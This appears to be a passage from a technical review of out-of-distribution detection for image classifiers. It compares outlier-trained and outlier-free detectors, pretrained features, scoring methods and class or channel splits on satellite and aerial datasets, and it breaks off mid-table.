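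3. Set the concentration of class c to 1 + N_c p(z|c), where N_c is the number of training examples in the class.

For a class with 1,000 training images, a density of 0.1 adds 100 to the concentration, and a density of 0.00001 adds only 0.01. A density has to integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere. Over most of the feature space it is low, and the output falls back to the flat distribution. This behaviour doesn't require anyone to choose outliers. However, an outlier with the same features as a normal image gets the same evidence.

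Other methods constrain the network to make such overlaps less likely. Spectral normalisation, for instance, limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which in suitable architectures helps prevent distant inputs from having similar features. Gillis and Trappenberg give their top rating for outlier detection both to methods that measure distance or density in features regularised in this or a similar way and to deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. They rate evidential, prior and posterior networks between medium and high, with better results for those that use either outliers or a density model. These ratings are qualitative and drawn from studies with different set-ups, so they cannot show whether outliers or a density model works better.

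### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

If detection depends on good features, ordinary progress in classification should improve it. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition* by withholding some classes of a dataset and comparing a classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes with its AUROC for detecting the withheld ones. Across three training methods and the standard small-image datasets, the correlation was 0.95. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both tasks.

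A test on ImageNet removes that problem by keeping the data fixed. Among ResNets of different sizes, the correlation was 1.00 for withheld classes unlike the known ones and 0.99 for similar ones. Across different architectures, it fell to 0.63 and 0.88, respectively.

Vaze and colleagues improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, and scored inputs by their largest logit. This beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks, without any special training for new classes. They attribute this to more accurate networks tending to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration concerns only the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated network can still be confident about an input from a new one.

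The relationship also weakens when classifiers differ little in accuracy. In the satellite experiment, using nearest neighbours, the most accurate classifier missed 20.8% of rural scenes and a slightly less accurate one missed 19.6%.

### Large pretrained models

A detector can use features learned from data other than the classifier's training set. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) took features from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and left the models unchanged. They fitted the single-mean Mahalanobis distance to in-distribution images, without labels or outliers. With a large DINOv3 model, the AUROC averaged 99.4% over nine tasks with small images. They had first reduced all the images to the same low resolution, so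 differences in resolution do not explain the result.

Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate score, which uses a small diffusion model to measure how typical an input's features are of their surroundings. It reached 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, a pair on which outlier exposure had barely helped in 2018. The comparison with the 2018 result favours the newer detector because its features come from a far stronger model. As the pretrained models grew, the difference between this score and the simpler one almost disappeared, for text as well as images.

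A detector built on pretrained features may use no training outliers, but the model that supplies those features was trained on a vast range of other images, some of which may well show the same kinds of object as the test outliers. Vaze and colleagues found that a transformer did better than its accuracy predicted, and noted that its pretraining had included the "unseen" classes. Li and colleagues saw a similar jump in models pretrained on the larger collection from which their test outliers came. In this respect, pretraining on broad data resembles the broad-outlier approach, except that nobody labels the extra images as outliers.

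Results are much worse on harder images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from ImageNet's labelling errors. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier re-labelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Annotators compared each image with similar ImageNet classes, using image searches and descriptions from a language model, and kept it only if they could agree on a specific label outside ImageNet's thousand classes. This left 655 images, including one of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

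Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 scores that need no training outliers. Even with the best score for each classifier, the share of outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images ranged from 80.2% for a ResNet-50 to 64.4% for the largest DINOv3 model. The test set is deliberately extreme, since the people who first labelled the images had mislabelled every one, and more than half show a close relative of the class they were mistaken for. Although the study did not test whether training outliers would have helped, it shows that scale has not solved detection of near outliers.

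### Choosing a score without outliers

An engineer who trains a detector without outliers still has to choose a score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on convolutional networks trained in three ways and on fine-tuned vision transformers. It groups the test outliers into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the features of a separate model.

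No score was best in every case. For the convolutional networks, the energy and the largest logit did best on near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features did best on far ones. For the transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a compressed description of normal data reconstructs an input's features. The best choice therefore depends partly on how far the outliers will be from normal data, which designers who reject training outliers say nobody can know in advance.

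Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detection scores from the network alone. They measured how tightly each class's training features cluster around their mean and how well the last layer's weights line up with those means. A simple model then predicted a shortlist of scores from these measurements. They fitted the model on one convolutional architecture, using outliers to find out which scores worked, and then applied it to another architecture without using any outliers.

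The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single fixed score did. This comparison favors the shortlist because it counts only the best of about eight scores on average. Against random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was 36% to 65%. On a separate set of ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well.

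Barkley and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of score matters less when the features are very strong. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the best score for the largest DINOv3 model beat the second best by only 2.8 points. But similar performance across scores is of little use when they all miss most of the outliers.

### Features that a classifier never learned

All these detectors rely on unfamiliar inputs having unusual features or uncertain predictions. Li and colleagues argue that nothing in a classifier's training guarantees either. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. With dogs as test outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Dogs are likely to share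 whatever separates a cat from an airplane and a truck, such as fur or four legs, so the network had no need to learn what separates cats from dogs.

A three-class network is easy to criticize, so Li and colleagues also examined networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and set of outliers, they used the true labels to train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of normal images from those of outliers, then tested it on held-out images. If even the oracle cannot separate the two groups, a detector trained without the outliers is unlikely to do so with the same features. Li and colleagues therefore treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as error that no feature-based detector can remove.

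Larger models reduced this error only slowly. When the outliers were photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, it was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model, which preceded DINOv3 and was pretrained on a very large image collection. The oracle is only an approximate bound, because a nonlinear detector such as nearest neighbours could in principle separate groups that a straight boundary cannot. It also assumes fixed features, which further training could change.

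On the same outliers, practical scores did far worse than the oracle. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the maximum softmax probability missed 77.4% of outliers with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the largest logit instead reduced the DINOv2 model's miss rate to 44.8%. The features contained much of the useful information, but the scores did not capture it.

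To find out why, Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined dimensions, which they chose using the outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. The full distance includes many directions unrelated to those outliers, and these obscure the few that are related.

This result suggests that a detector needs examples of outliers to learn which directions matter. However, the dimensions that worked best for one set of outliers made the same network worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals, as critics of training on outliers would predict. Li and colleagues are no more hopeful about outlier exposure or an added outlier class, and recommend methods that directly estimate how likely an input is to come from a different distribution.

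### Is density the right target?

Modelling the density of the in-distribution data directly, as posterior networks do for features, might meet that demand. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Position* that any full account of uncertainty needs this density, because doubt about the label cannot show whether the input belongs to the training domain. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they did not systematically disagree more about images of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. They accept that an accurate density for images is still very hard to learn.

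Li and colleagues object that even a perfect density model would measure something other than whether an input is an outlier. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model of how common each breed is would rate every dog as 100 times as unusual as every cat, which doesn't help detect airplanes. Detection depends on the ratio between the density of the outliers and that of the normal data, and the normal data determine only the second of these.

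They also give a one-dimensional example, with normal data from N(0,1) and outliers from N(2,1). The true density ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 92.1%. A more accurate density model can therefore be less good at detecting outliers. But the wrong density does better here only because it happens to be centred on the opposite side of the normal data from the outliers. If the outliers came from N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the true density would still reach 85.5%. The example is therefore an argument for using the accurate density when the location of the outliers is unknown.

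An experiment with real features is harder to rebut. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. At every step, the model fitted the normal data worse but detected new classes better.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

A detector trained without outliers can also have blind spots that come from the classifier's task. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained these artefacts. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The effect is named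 after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Red and black artefacts might appear in different kinds of photograph, and that could explain the difference. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the colour charts and left the rest of each image alone:

1. Outline the chart and compute its average colour.
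2. If the chart is red, orange or yellow, shift its colours so that the average becomes black.
3. If it is green, blue, black or grey, shift them so that the average matches that of a skin lesion.
4. Keep the variation between pixels, so that the chart's texture stays the same.

Most of the 40 detection methods still did better on the lesion-coloured charts. In a second experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the classifier's task data instead of the artefact. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. With ordinary X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares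 were equally new to both networks, so the difference must come from the features the networks had learned to use.

Training outliers cannot have caused most of this. Two of the 40 methods used CIFAR-10 as training outliers, but the largest group, 17 methods that score a network's internal features, used none. That group lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when real artefacts did not match the lesions' colour, compared with 1.5 for methods based on the network's output. The output-based methods were not necessarily better detectors, since methods with higher AUROCs tended to drop somewhat more. The missed artefacts matter in practice because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20.

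Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how feature-based scores treat variation. Differences in artefact colour tended to lie along directions in which the normal features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. For example, a shift of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance. A black mark can therefore change the features considerably and still score as nearly normal.

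Varying the colours of the training images did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour worked better. Anthony and colleagues used colour charts to find those directions, then applied the correction to ink marks, where it narrowed the gap for several methods. The more successful remedy for this weakness in detectors trained without outliers therefore required examples of outliers, although of a different kind from those it was meant to detect.

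## Withheld classes: why some splits are easier than others

How much training outliers help depends on how the classes are split. In 2022, Gawlikowski and colleagues ran the same methods on 16 class splits of satellite and aerial images. On every split, their Dirichlet prior network, DPN-RS, beat an evidential network, which trains without outliers, by margins ranging from under five points of AUROC to about 31. Several explanations for this range are plausible, but none fits all the results.

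### The datasets and their splits

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID | Aerial photographs, over 300 per class | 30 | 600 × 600, reduced to 256 × 256 |
| UC Merced | Aerial photographs, 100 per class, about 30 cm per pixel | 21 | 256 × 256 |
| So2Sat LCZ42 | Satellite patches, 352,366 in the part used here, 10 m per pixel | 17 | 32 × 32 |

For the two aerial datasets, the networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For LCZ42, Gawlikowski and colleagues used an architecture designed for that dataset. They trained on 70% of the images, tested on the other 30%, and repeated every experiment seven times.

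AID was divided into three groups of ten classes and UC Merced into three groups of seven, once by hand and five times at random. In the hand-made splits, the in-distribution data are mostly natural scenes such as forests and beaches, and built scenes are used as both the training outliers and the test outliers.

The LCZ42 groups are urban areas, non-urban land and water. Gawlikowski and colleagues call non-urban land "vegetation", but two of its six classes are bare rock or paving and bare soil or sand. Urban areas and non-urban land each served as in-distribution data, with the other two groups as outliers in either order. Water appeared only as an outlier because it is a single class, which leaves a classifier nothing to tell apart.

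### Results on land cover

The table gives the average AUROC and its standard deviation over the seven runs, using mutual information as the outlier score.

| Split | DPN-RS | Evidential network | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban / non-urban / water | 99.2 ± 0.3% | 78.2 ± 5.1% | 21 |
| Urban / water / non-urban | 87.7 ± 2.0% | 56.9 ± 7.9% | 31 |
| Non-urban / urban / water | 86.1 ± 3.4% | 81.5 ± 6.1% | 5 |
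| Non-urban / water / urban | 94.2 ± 1.0% | 86.7 ± 1.6% | 8 |

The evidential network is trained without outliers, so its results indicate how hard each task is without them. It did worst at telling non-urban land from normal urban images, the task on which DPN-RS had its largest lead. This might mean that training outliers help most on the tasks that are hardest without them.

The gains differ partly because a detector at 57% has 43 points left to gain and one at 87% has only 13. The AUROC is the share of pairs of normal images and outliers that a detector orders correctly, so another way to compare the methods is by the share of wrongly ordered pairs that DPN-RS eliminated. That share was 97% for urban / non-urban / water, 72% for urban / water / non-urban (the split with the 31-point lead), 56% for non-urban / water / urban and 25% for non-urban / urban / water.

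The 31-point lead also depends on the score and on the evidential network's loss. With the maximum softmax probability, DPN-RS led by 25 points on urban / non-urban / water and by 17 on urban / water / non-urban. Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues ran both urban splits five times with a different evidential loss in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection for Remote Sensing*. The evidential network then scored 75.3% and 71.8%, and the network trained on outliers led by 24 and 18 points. The lead was still large in all these comparisons when urban areas were the normal data. When non-urban land was the normal data, the lead was much smaller for every score in the 2022 study.

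DPN-RS and the evidential network differ in their losses as well as in their use of outliers, so the lead does not measure the effect of outliers alone. Other Dirichlet prior networks in the study trained on the same outliers and did far worse. On urban / water / non-urban, the network with the forward loss reached 35.2%, well below both guessing and the evidential network. The network with the reverse loss reached 73.3% on that split and 78.0% on non-urban / water / urban, where it was almost nine points below the evidential network.

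The networks with these failures also classified poorly. The forward-loss network classified only 65% of urban images correctly, compared with 89% for DPN-RS, and the reverse-loss network was 81% accurate on non-urban land, compared with 96% for DPN-RS. The choice of Dirichlet loss mattered a great deal on this dataset, and a bad choice could hurt performance more than the outliers helped it. Bitterwolf and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the choice among several common outlier losses hardly mattered.

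#### Is water a bad training outlier?

When urban areas were the normal class, DPN-RS scored 87.7% with water as the training outliers and 99.2% with non-urban land. When non-urban land was the normal class, it scored 94.2% with water and 86.1% with urban areas. Water may therefore be a poor training outlier for urban data but a good one for non-urban data.

With only three groups, though, swapping the training outliers also swaps the test outliers. The evidential network shows the same pattern without training on any outliers. It detected water more easily than non-urban land when urban areas were normal, and urban areas more easily than water when non-urban land was normal. Differences in test difficulty could therefore explain the direction of both results. The non-urban result is also unstable, because the two splits nearly tie, at 90.0% and 90.3%, with the maximum softmax probability.

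### Results on aerial photographs

The next table uses the maximum softmax probability. The two datasets' random splits are unrelated, even when they have the same number.

| Split | AID, DPN-RS | AID, evidential | UC Merced, DPN-RS | UC Merced, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural / built / built | 98.3% | 80.5% | 99.8% | 88.7% |
| Random 1 | 94.6% | 89.1% | 98.4% | 86.3% |
| Random 2 | 93.2% | 82.6% | 95.9% | 85.5% |
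| Random 3 | 93.7% | 85.2% | 97.4% | 90.5% |
| Random 4 | 94.9% | 88.5% | 99.2% | 91.0% |
| Random 5 | 97.9% | 91.4% | 95.4% | 90.4% |

The evidential network's standard deviation on UC Merced was between 3 and 8 points, so the differences between its splits there mean little. On AID, the evidential network had its lowest AUROC on the hand-made split and DPN-RS had its highest. DPN-RS led by 18 points on that split, compared with 5 to 11 on the random splits.

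The evidential network's trouble with this split is surprising, because an airport looks nothing like a forest to a person, and the network classified the natural scenes more accurately (96.8%) than the normal classes of any random split. On LCZ42, its easiest task was detecting urban areas among non-urban land. The two experiments differ in resolution, network and exact classes, and the study doesn't explain the reversal. The results show at least that built scenes are not always easy to detect among natural ones.

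### Closeness to the normal classes

The most natural explanation for a hard split is that the test outliers resemble some of the normal classes. Checking this requires a measure of resemblance that is independent of detection results. Vaze and colleagues built two such measures for their Semantic Shift Benchmark.

For birds, they used a dataset whose images are labelled with 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They represented each species by how often each attribute appears in its images. They trained classifiers on 100 species and sorted another 100 by how similar their attribute frequencies were to those of the first 100. They did much the same for aircraft.

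For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues used the dataset's tree of categories, in which an elephant is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. They measured the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them in this tree. For each outside class, they added up the distances to all thousand known classes, then used these totals to pick an easy and a hard set of 1,000 classes each. The table shows the AUROC of a classifier trained without outliers, using its largest logit as the score.

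| Dataset | Easy classes | Harder classes |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% |

Classes closer to the training classes were harder to detect in every case. The number of outside classes made much less difference. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen outside classes from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC on ImageNet fell by only about 0.6 points.

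Adding up distances to all the known classes can make a hard class look easy, because a single close relative is enough to confuse a classifier. If 999 known classes were vehicles and one was a trout, a salmon would have a large total distance and count as easy. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the steps to the nearest known class, using photographs of 10,000 species and their biological classification. A new species is one step away if the known classes include another species of the same genus, and two steps away if they include only species from other genera in its family. When the known classes are 745 bird species, 297 of the withheld species are one step away and 4,607 are at the maximum of seven.

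Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, since a pretrained model might already have learned about the withheld species. They found that the best outlier score depends on the distance: scores based on the classifier's logits or probabilities did best for close relatives. They also point out that random splits mix close and distant classes, so an average can hide a failure on the close ones. Newer work such as *SphOR* (2025) still reports results separately for the easy and hard sets of Vaze and colleagues. Close relatives make up more than half of the difficult 2026 test set by Rozumnyi and colleagues.

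Closeness in meaning does not always predict difficulty, because a distant class is easy to detect only if the score responds to whatever makes it distant. An aerial photograph of a city is closer in meaning to an aerial photograph of a forest than to a picture of a plate of food. In the tests by Dimitrić and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector's results matched this ordering with all four classifiers, but those of the maximum softmax probability did not. With a classifier trained on rotated, shifted and otherwise altered images, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.3% for rural scenes, 86.2% for food and 84.5% for everyday objects.

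### When two classes swap roles

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, prefer withholding each class of a dataset in turn to relying on one fixed split, which may happen to favour some methods. They trained networks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, without outliers, and used the maximum softmax probability to detect the tenth. The table shows the average precision, an estimate of the AUPR, for five of the ten withheld classes. Guessing would score about 10%. The last column is for networks that were also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

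| Withheld class | Ordinary classifier | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 14.1% | 17.4% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 32.1% |
| Truck | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 53.1% |
| Deer | 49.1% | 50.4% |

Detection of automobiles was barely better than guessing, and deer were easiest for the ordinary classifier. *GHOST*, a more recent method that models each class's features as a separate Gaussian, is based on a similar observation that open-set performance can vary greatly between classes.

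Distance alone cannot explain why some splits are easier, because the distance between two groups is the same whichever one is withheld, yet the scores differ. Automobiles are presumably hard to detect because trucks remain among the normal classes, but trucks scored almost twice as high, although their closest relative in CIFAR-10 is the automobile. Cats likewise scored well above dogs. The asymmetry was larger in the land-cover results, where the evidential network's AUROC was 56.9% for non-urban land among normal urban images and 86.7% for urban areas among normal non-urban images.

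#### Overlap among the normal classes

Swapping the withheld classes with the training classes changes the classifier's task. Telling a compact mid-rise district from a compact low-rise one is difficult in a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, and the evidential network classified only about 82% of urban images correctly, compared with 94% of non-urban ones. If a classifier's predictions for normal images are often uncertain, those images get high outlier scores and are hard to separate from real outliers.

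Suppose a fifth of the normal images are so ambiguous that their scores have the same distribution as those of outliers, while the rest score lower than every outlier. An outlier then scores higher than an ambiguous image half the time, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Overlap could therefore lower the urban splits' AUROC by several points, but the overlap would have to be far worse than in this example to bring the AUROC down to 57% by itself.

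Changing the score also tests the overlap explanation, because mutual information is meant to exclude uncertainty about which known class fits. On urban / water / non-urban, switching DPN-RS from maximum softmax probability to mutual information raised AUROC from 75.5% to 87.7%, as the explanation predicts. But on non-urban / urban / water, the same switch lowered AUROC from 90.3% to 86.1%, which the explanation does not predict.

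Ahmed and Courville's tests on groups of similar ImageNet classes also suggest that overlap makes detection harder. They used six kinds of spider and six kinds of fungus, withholding one kind at a time, so guessing would give an average precision of 16.7% in both groups. For spiders, average precision was 21.2% and classification accuracy was 68%. For fungi, they were 42.6% and 88%. But overlap and closeness are hard to separate here, because if the known spiders look alike, the withheld one probably looks like them too.

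In CIFAR-10, accuracy explains very little of the difference between splits. It stayed between 95.6% and 97.1% whichever class Ahmed and Courville withheld, while average precision varied more than threefold. Covering a random patch near the centre of each training image raised mean accuracy slightly, from 96.0% to 96.3%, but lowered mean average precision from 34.9% to 34.4%. Vaze and colleagues had found a strong link between accuracy and detection, but this result suggests that the link depends on how a classifier becomes more accurate.

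### Missing familiar features

Asymmetries between splits are easier to understand through the familiarity hypothesis, which Lang and colleagues take up. According to this hypothesis, a classifier detects new classes mainly by the absence of features it knows, not by the presence of new ones. Swapping the known and withheld classes changes which features the network learns to use, and so can change how easily it detects the outlier. For example, a network that recognises trucks by their wheels and windscreens may miss a car because it has both, while one that recognises cars by a low, rounded roof may detect a truck because that feature is missing.

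The hypothesis implies two kinds of error. A known object half hidden behind a tree could cause a false alarm, because some of its familiar features are missing. An unknown animal standing next to a known one could go unnoticed, because the known animal supplies all the features the network needs. The hypothesis also fits a reason Vaze and colleagues give for using the largest logit. Images of new classes tend to produce features of smaller overall size, and softmax discards much of this information.

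Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake a new class for a similar known one with high confidence. Their method discourages the network from learning features that identify broad groups, such as a family of birds, so that it relies more on features specific to one species. This improved AUROC for new classes closely related to known ones by up to 2% over standard training. The gain may be small because shared features are only part of the problem or because the method removes few of them.

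Ahmed and Courville trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, so that it would learn more features whose absence could reveal an outlier. Predicting rotation requires some knowledge of an object's overall shape, not just its texture. As the table shows, this helped a great deal when cats were withheld and very little when trucks were. It raised the average over all ten classes from 34.9% to 40.2%, without using any outliers in training.

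In the 2021 conference paper, Gawlikowski and colleagues show six satellite test images scored by a network trained on urban / non-urban / water. Two water patches got a total evidence of 0.14 and 0.60, low as intended, but a third got 11.4. Two urban patches got at least ten million, while a third got only 0.69. They suggest that a clear edge in the third water patch and blur in the third urban patch may explain these exceptions. If so, the network associated sharp edges with cities. Six chosen images cannot establish this, but it would explain why open water, which mostly has no such edges, was so easy to detect.

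### Coverage by the training outliers

Closeness, overlap and missing features would affect a detector whether or not it trains on outliers. Coverage, the degree to which the training outliers resemble the test outliers, matters only for detectors that do. Coverage is the most obvious explanation for DPN-RS's 18-point lead on AID's hand-made split. In that split, the training outliers included airports, churches and medium and dense housing, and the test outliers included railway stations, schools and sparse housing. A detector could identify both groups by their roofs and roads.

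Coverage also helps explain the land-cover splits in which urban areas are the normal data. Non-urban land consists of six varied classes that, like water, have few buildings. A network trained on these classes as outliers could learn to lower its evidence wherever buildings are missing, and would then detect water easily. If water is the only training outlier, the network can learn to recognise just smooth, dark surfaces, which helps little in detecting forests or scrub. The 99.2% on urban / non-urban / water also shows that the network did not rely on vegetation alone to recognise outliers, perhaps because the training outliers included rock, sand and bare soil.

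The evidence for coverage is weaker elsewhere. On UC Merced, DPN-RS led by 11 points on the hand-made split but by 12 on the first random one. Two random AID splits also count against coverage. In the second, the normal classes include medium and dense housing and the test outliers include sparse housing, but none of the training outliers is residential. In the fifth, sparse housing is normal, medium housing is a training outlier and dense housing is a test outlier, so the training outliers cover housing well. DPN-RS did better on the fifth split (97.9%) than on the second (93.2%), but so did the evidential network, and DPN-RS led by more on the second. However, housing is only one of about ten classes in each group, and its effect can't be determined without separate results for each class.

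In an earlier experiment, Gawlikowski and colleagues kept water as the test outlier and narrowed the training outliers. In one split, urban areas were normal and non-urban areas were the training outliers. In the other, both urban areas and vegetation were normal, and rock and paving were the only training outliers. The table compares their Dirichlet prior network, scored by mutual information, with a binary classifier trained to separate the same normal data from the same outliers.

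| Training outliers | Regions | Dirichlet prior network | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-urban land | Seen in training | 99.2% | 91.9% |
| All non-urban land | New | 96.3% | 90.7% |
| Rock and paving | Seen in training | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| Rock and paving | New | 87.0% | 53.7% |

Both methods did worse with the narrower set of outliers, especially in new regions, where the binary classifier was little better than guessing. A classifier can separate rock and paving from everything else without learning anything about water. The other network also learned to classify the normal images, which evidently gave it useful features. But the normal data changed along with the outliers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either.

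### Image resolution and the cross-dataset test

Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute the generally lower results on LCZ42 to its low resolution and to how similar its classes look. Resolution may well matter, but the datasets also differ in their classes, size and networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much. Resolution cannot explain the differences within LCZ42, where all the images have the same resolution. DPN-RS also did better on urban / non-urban / water than on most splits of the much sharper aerial photographs.

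The data in the three roles can also differ in resolution. In another experiment, Gawlikowski and colleagues used all of UC Merced as in-distribution data and the two other datasets as outliers. The table gives the AUROC of DPN-RS for four scores.

| Split | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Mutual information | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced / AID / LCZ42 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
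| UC Merced / LCZ42 / AID | 89.7% | 90.1% | 81.3% | 87.2% |

They conclude that LCZ42 is easier to detect because its resolution is much lower than UC Merced's. Supporters of targeted outliers could add that AID is the outlier set closer to the normal data, and that a boundary learned close to the normal data also worked further away. The results fit both explanations because the experiments again swapped the training and test outliers at the same time.

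This test also differs from the splits within one dataset. UC Merced and AID both contain forests, beaches, rivers, car parks and storage tanks. A network trained with AID as outliers has to accept a forest from UC Merced and reject one from AID, which it can do only through cues such as resolution, colour or processing. The same cues would easily distinguish a satellite patch in which each pixel covers ten metres, so the network could reach 100% without recognising any unfamiliar class.

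## Withheld sensor channels and withheld regions

Besides splitting the data by class, which changes what the images show, Gawlikowski and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 that kept the same classes and withheld either colour channels or regions of the world. DPN-RS, which trains on outliers, beat the evidential network, which does not, on nearly all of these splits. On two of the channel splits, however, DPN-RS did much worse than guessing.

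### One scene in three colours

In a channel split such as red / green / blue, the normal data, training outliers and test outliers show the same scenes, but each set uses a different colour channel. The detector has to be confident about the red picture of an airport and uncertain about the green picture of the same airport, although the runways are just as visible in both. It therefore cannot succeed by recognising an unfamiliar kind of object.

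Gawlikowski and colleagues use these splits to imitate a change of sensor. A new camera often records somewhat different wavelengths, and the splits reproduce this difference. Because all three channels come from the same instrument, the splits leave out differences in resolution, noise, viewing angle and processing, as well as differences in physics, such as those between a camera and a radar. The LCZ42 satellite dataset includes matching Sentinel-1 radar patches, which would have allowed a harsher test, but the study used only the optical images.

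### Results on satellite patches

The table gives the average AUROC over seven runs on LCZ42.

| Split | DPN-RS, mutual information | DPN-RS, maximum softmax probability | Evidential network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red / green / blue | 95.5% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| Red / blue / green | 82.3% | 78.3% | 59.4% |
| Green / red / blue | 35.6% | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| Green / blue / red | 26.8% | 43.4% | 53.2% |
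| Blue / red / green | 86.6% | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| Blue / green / red | 96.8% | 96.2% | 35.3% |

DPN-RS scored 23 to 62 points higher than the evidential network on mutual-information AUROC when the normal channel was red or blue, but 24 and 26 points lower on the two splits where it was green. On green / blue / red, it rated the red picture as more normal than the green one in almost three quarters of pairs, although it had trained on green pictures as normal data. The standard deviations on the two green splits were only 0.3 and 2.0 points, so the poor results were consistent across training runs. The 2021 conference paper reported only one of the six splits, red / green / blue, with the same 95.5%.

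The failure looks milder when measured by maximum softmax probability, but DPN-RS still scores below the evidential network's 60.0% and 53.4% on the green splits. The two measures probably differ because mutual information depends heavily on total evidence, which DPN-RS raises or lowers according to the training outliers. The maximum softmax probability also falls when the network is unsure of the class. A network trained on green pictures may well be less sure what a red one shows, which would partly offset the misplaced evidence.

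The study's three other Dirichlet prior networks had the same problem as DPN-RS. By maximum softmax probability, green / blue / red was the worst split for all four, with AUROCs between 41% and 47%.

An AUROC far below 50% can also have other causes. The network trained with the forward loss reached only 12.3% on red / green / blue and 9.5% on blue / green / red when scored by mutual information. It classified only 45% and 62% of the normal images correctly on those splits, and the forward loss tends to produce less evidence for ambiguous normal images than for outliers. The same network reached 71.9% and 90.3% when scored by maximum softmax probability, so the loss is a more likely cause of the low AUROCs than the choice of channels.

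The evidential network's 35.3% on blue / green / red is also a reversed ranking, even though this network was trained without outliers. For each pair of channels, it did worse when the test channel was the redder of the two. This may be because the atmosphere scatters blue light most, so blue satellite images have less contrast, and the stronger contrast of red images might produce more evidence. But the evidential network stayed above 50% on both green splits, so such a bias does not explain why DPN-RS fell so far below 50% there.

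### Outliers on one side only

Gawlikowski and colleagues do not discuss the two reversed splits, but we can infer a possible explanation from the one-dimensional example. Green lies between red and blue in wavelength. To separate green pictures from red ones, a network needs to learn only a cue that changes from green to red. Blue pictures lie on the other side of green, so by that cue they look even less like the red training outliers than green pictures do.

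The same reasoning fits the other four splits. When red is the normal channel, green and blue both lie on the same side of it, so a boundary learned from either should help detect the other. The more distant channel should also be easier to detect, which matches the results in the table.

Suppose, as a rough model, that each channel is normally distributed along a single line with standard deviation 1, and that green lies between red and blue. The 82.3% on red / blue / green then implies a distance of 1.31 between red and green, and the 86.6% on blue / red / green implies 1.57 between blue and green. Under these assumptions, the two distances determine the results for the remaining splits.

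| Split | Calculated AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Red / green / blue | 97.9% | 95.5% |
| Blue / green / red | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Green / red / blue | 13.4% | 35.6% |
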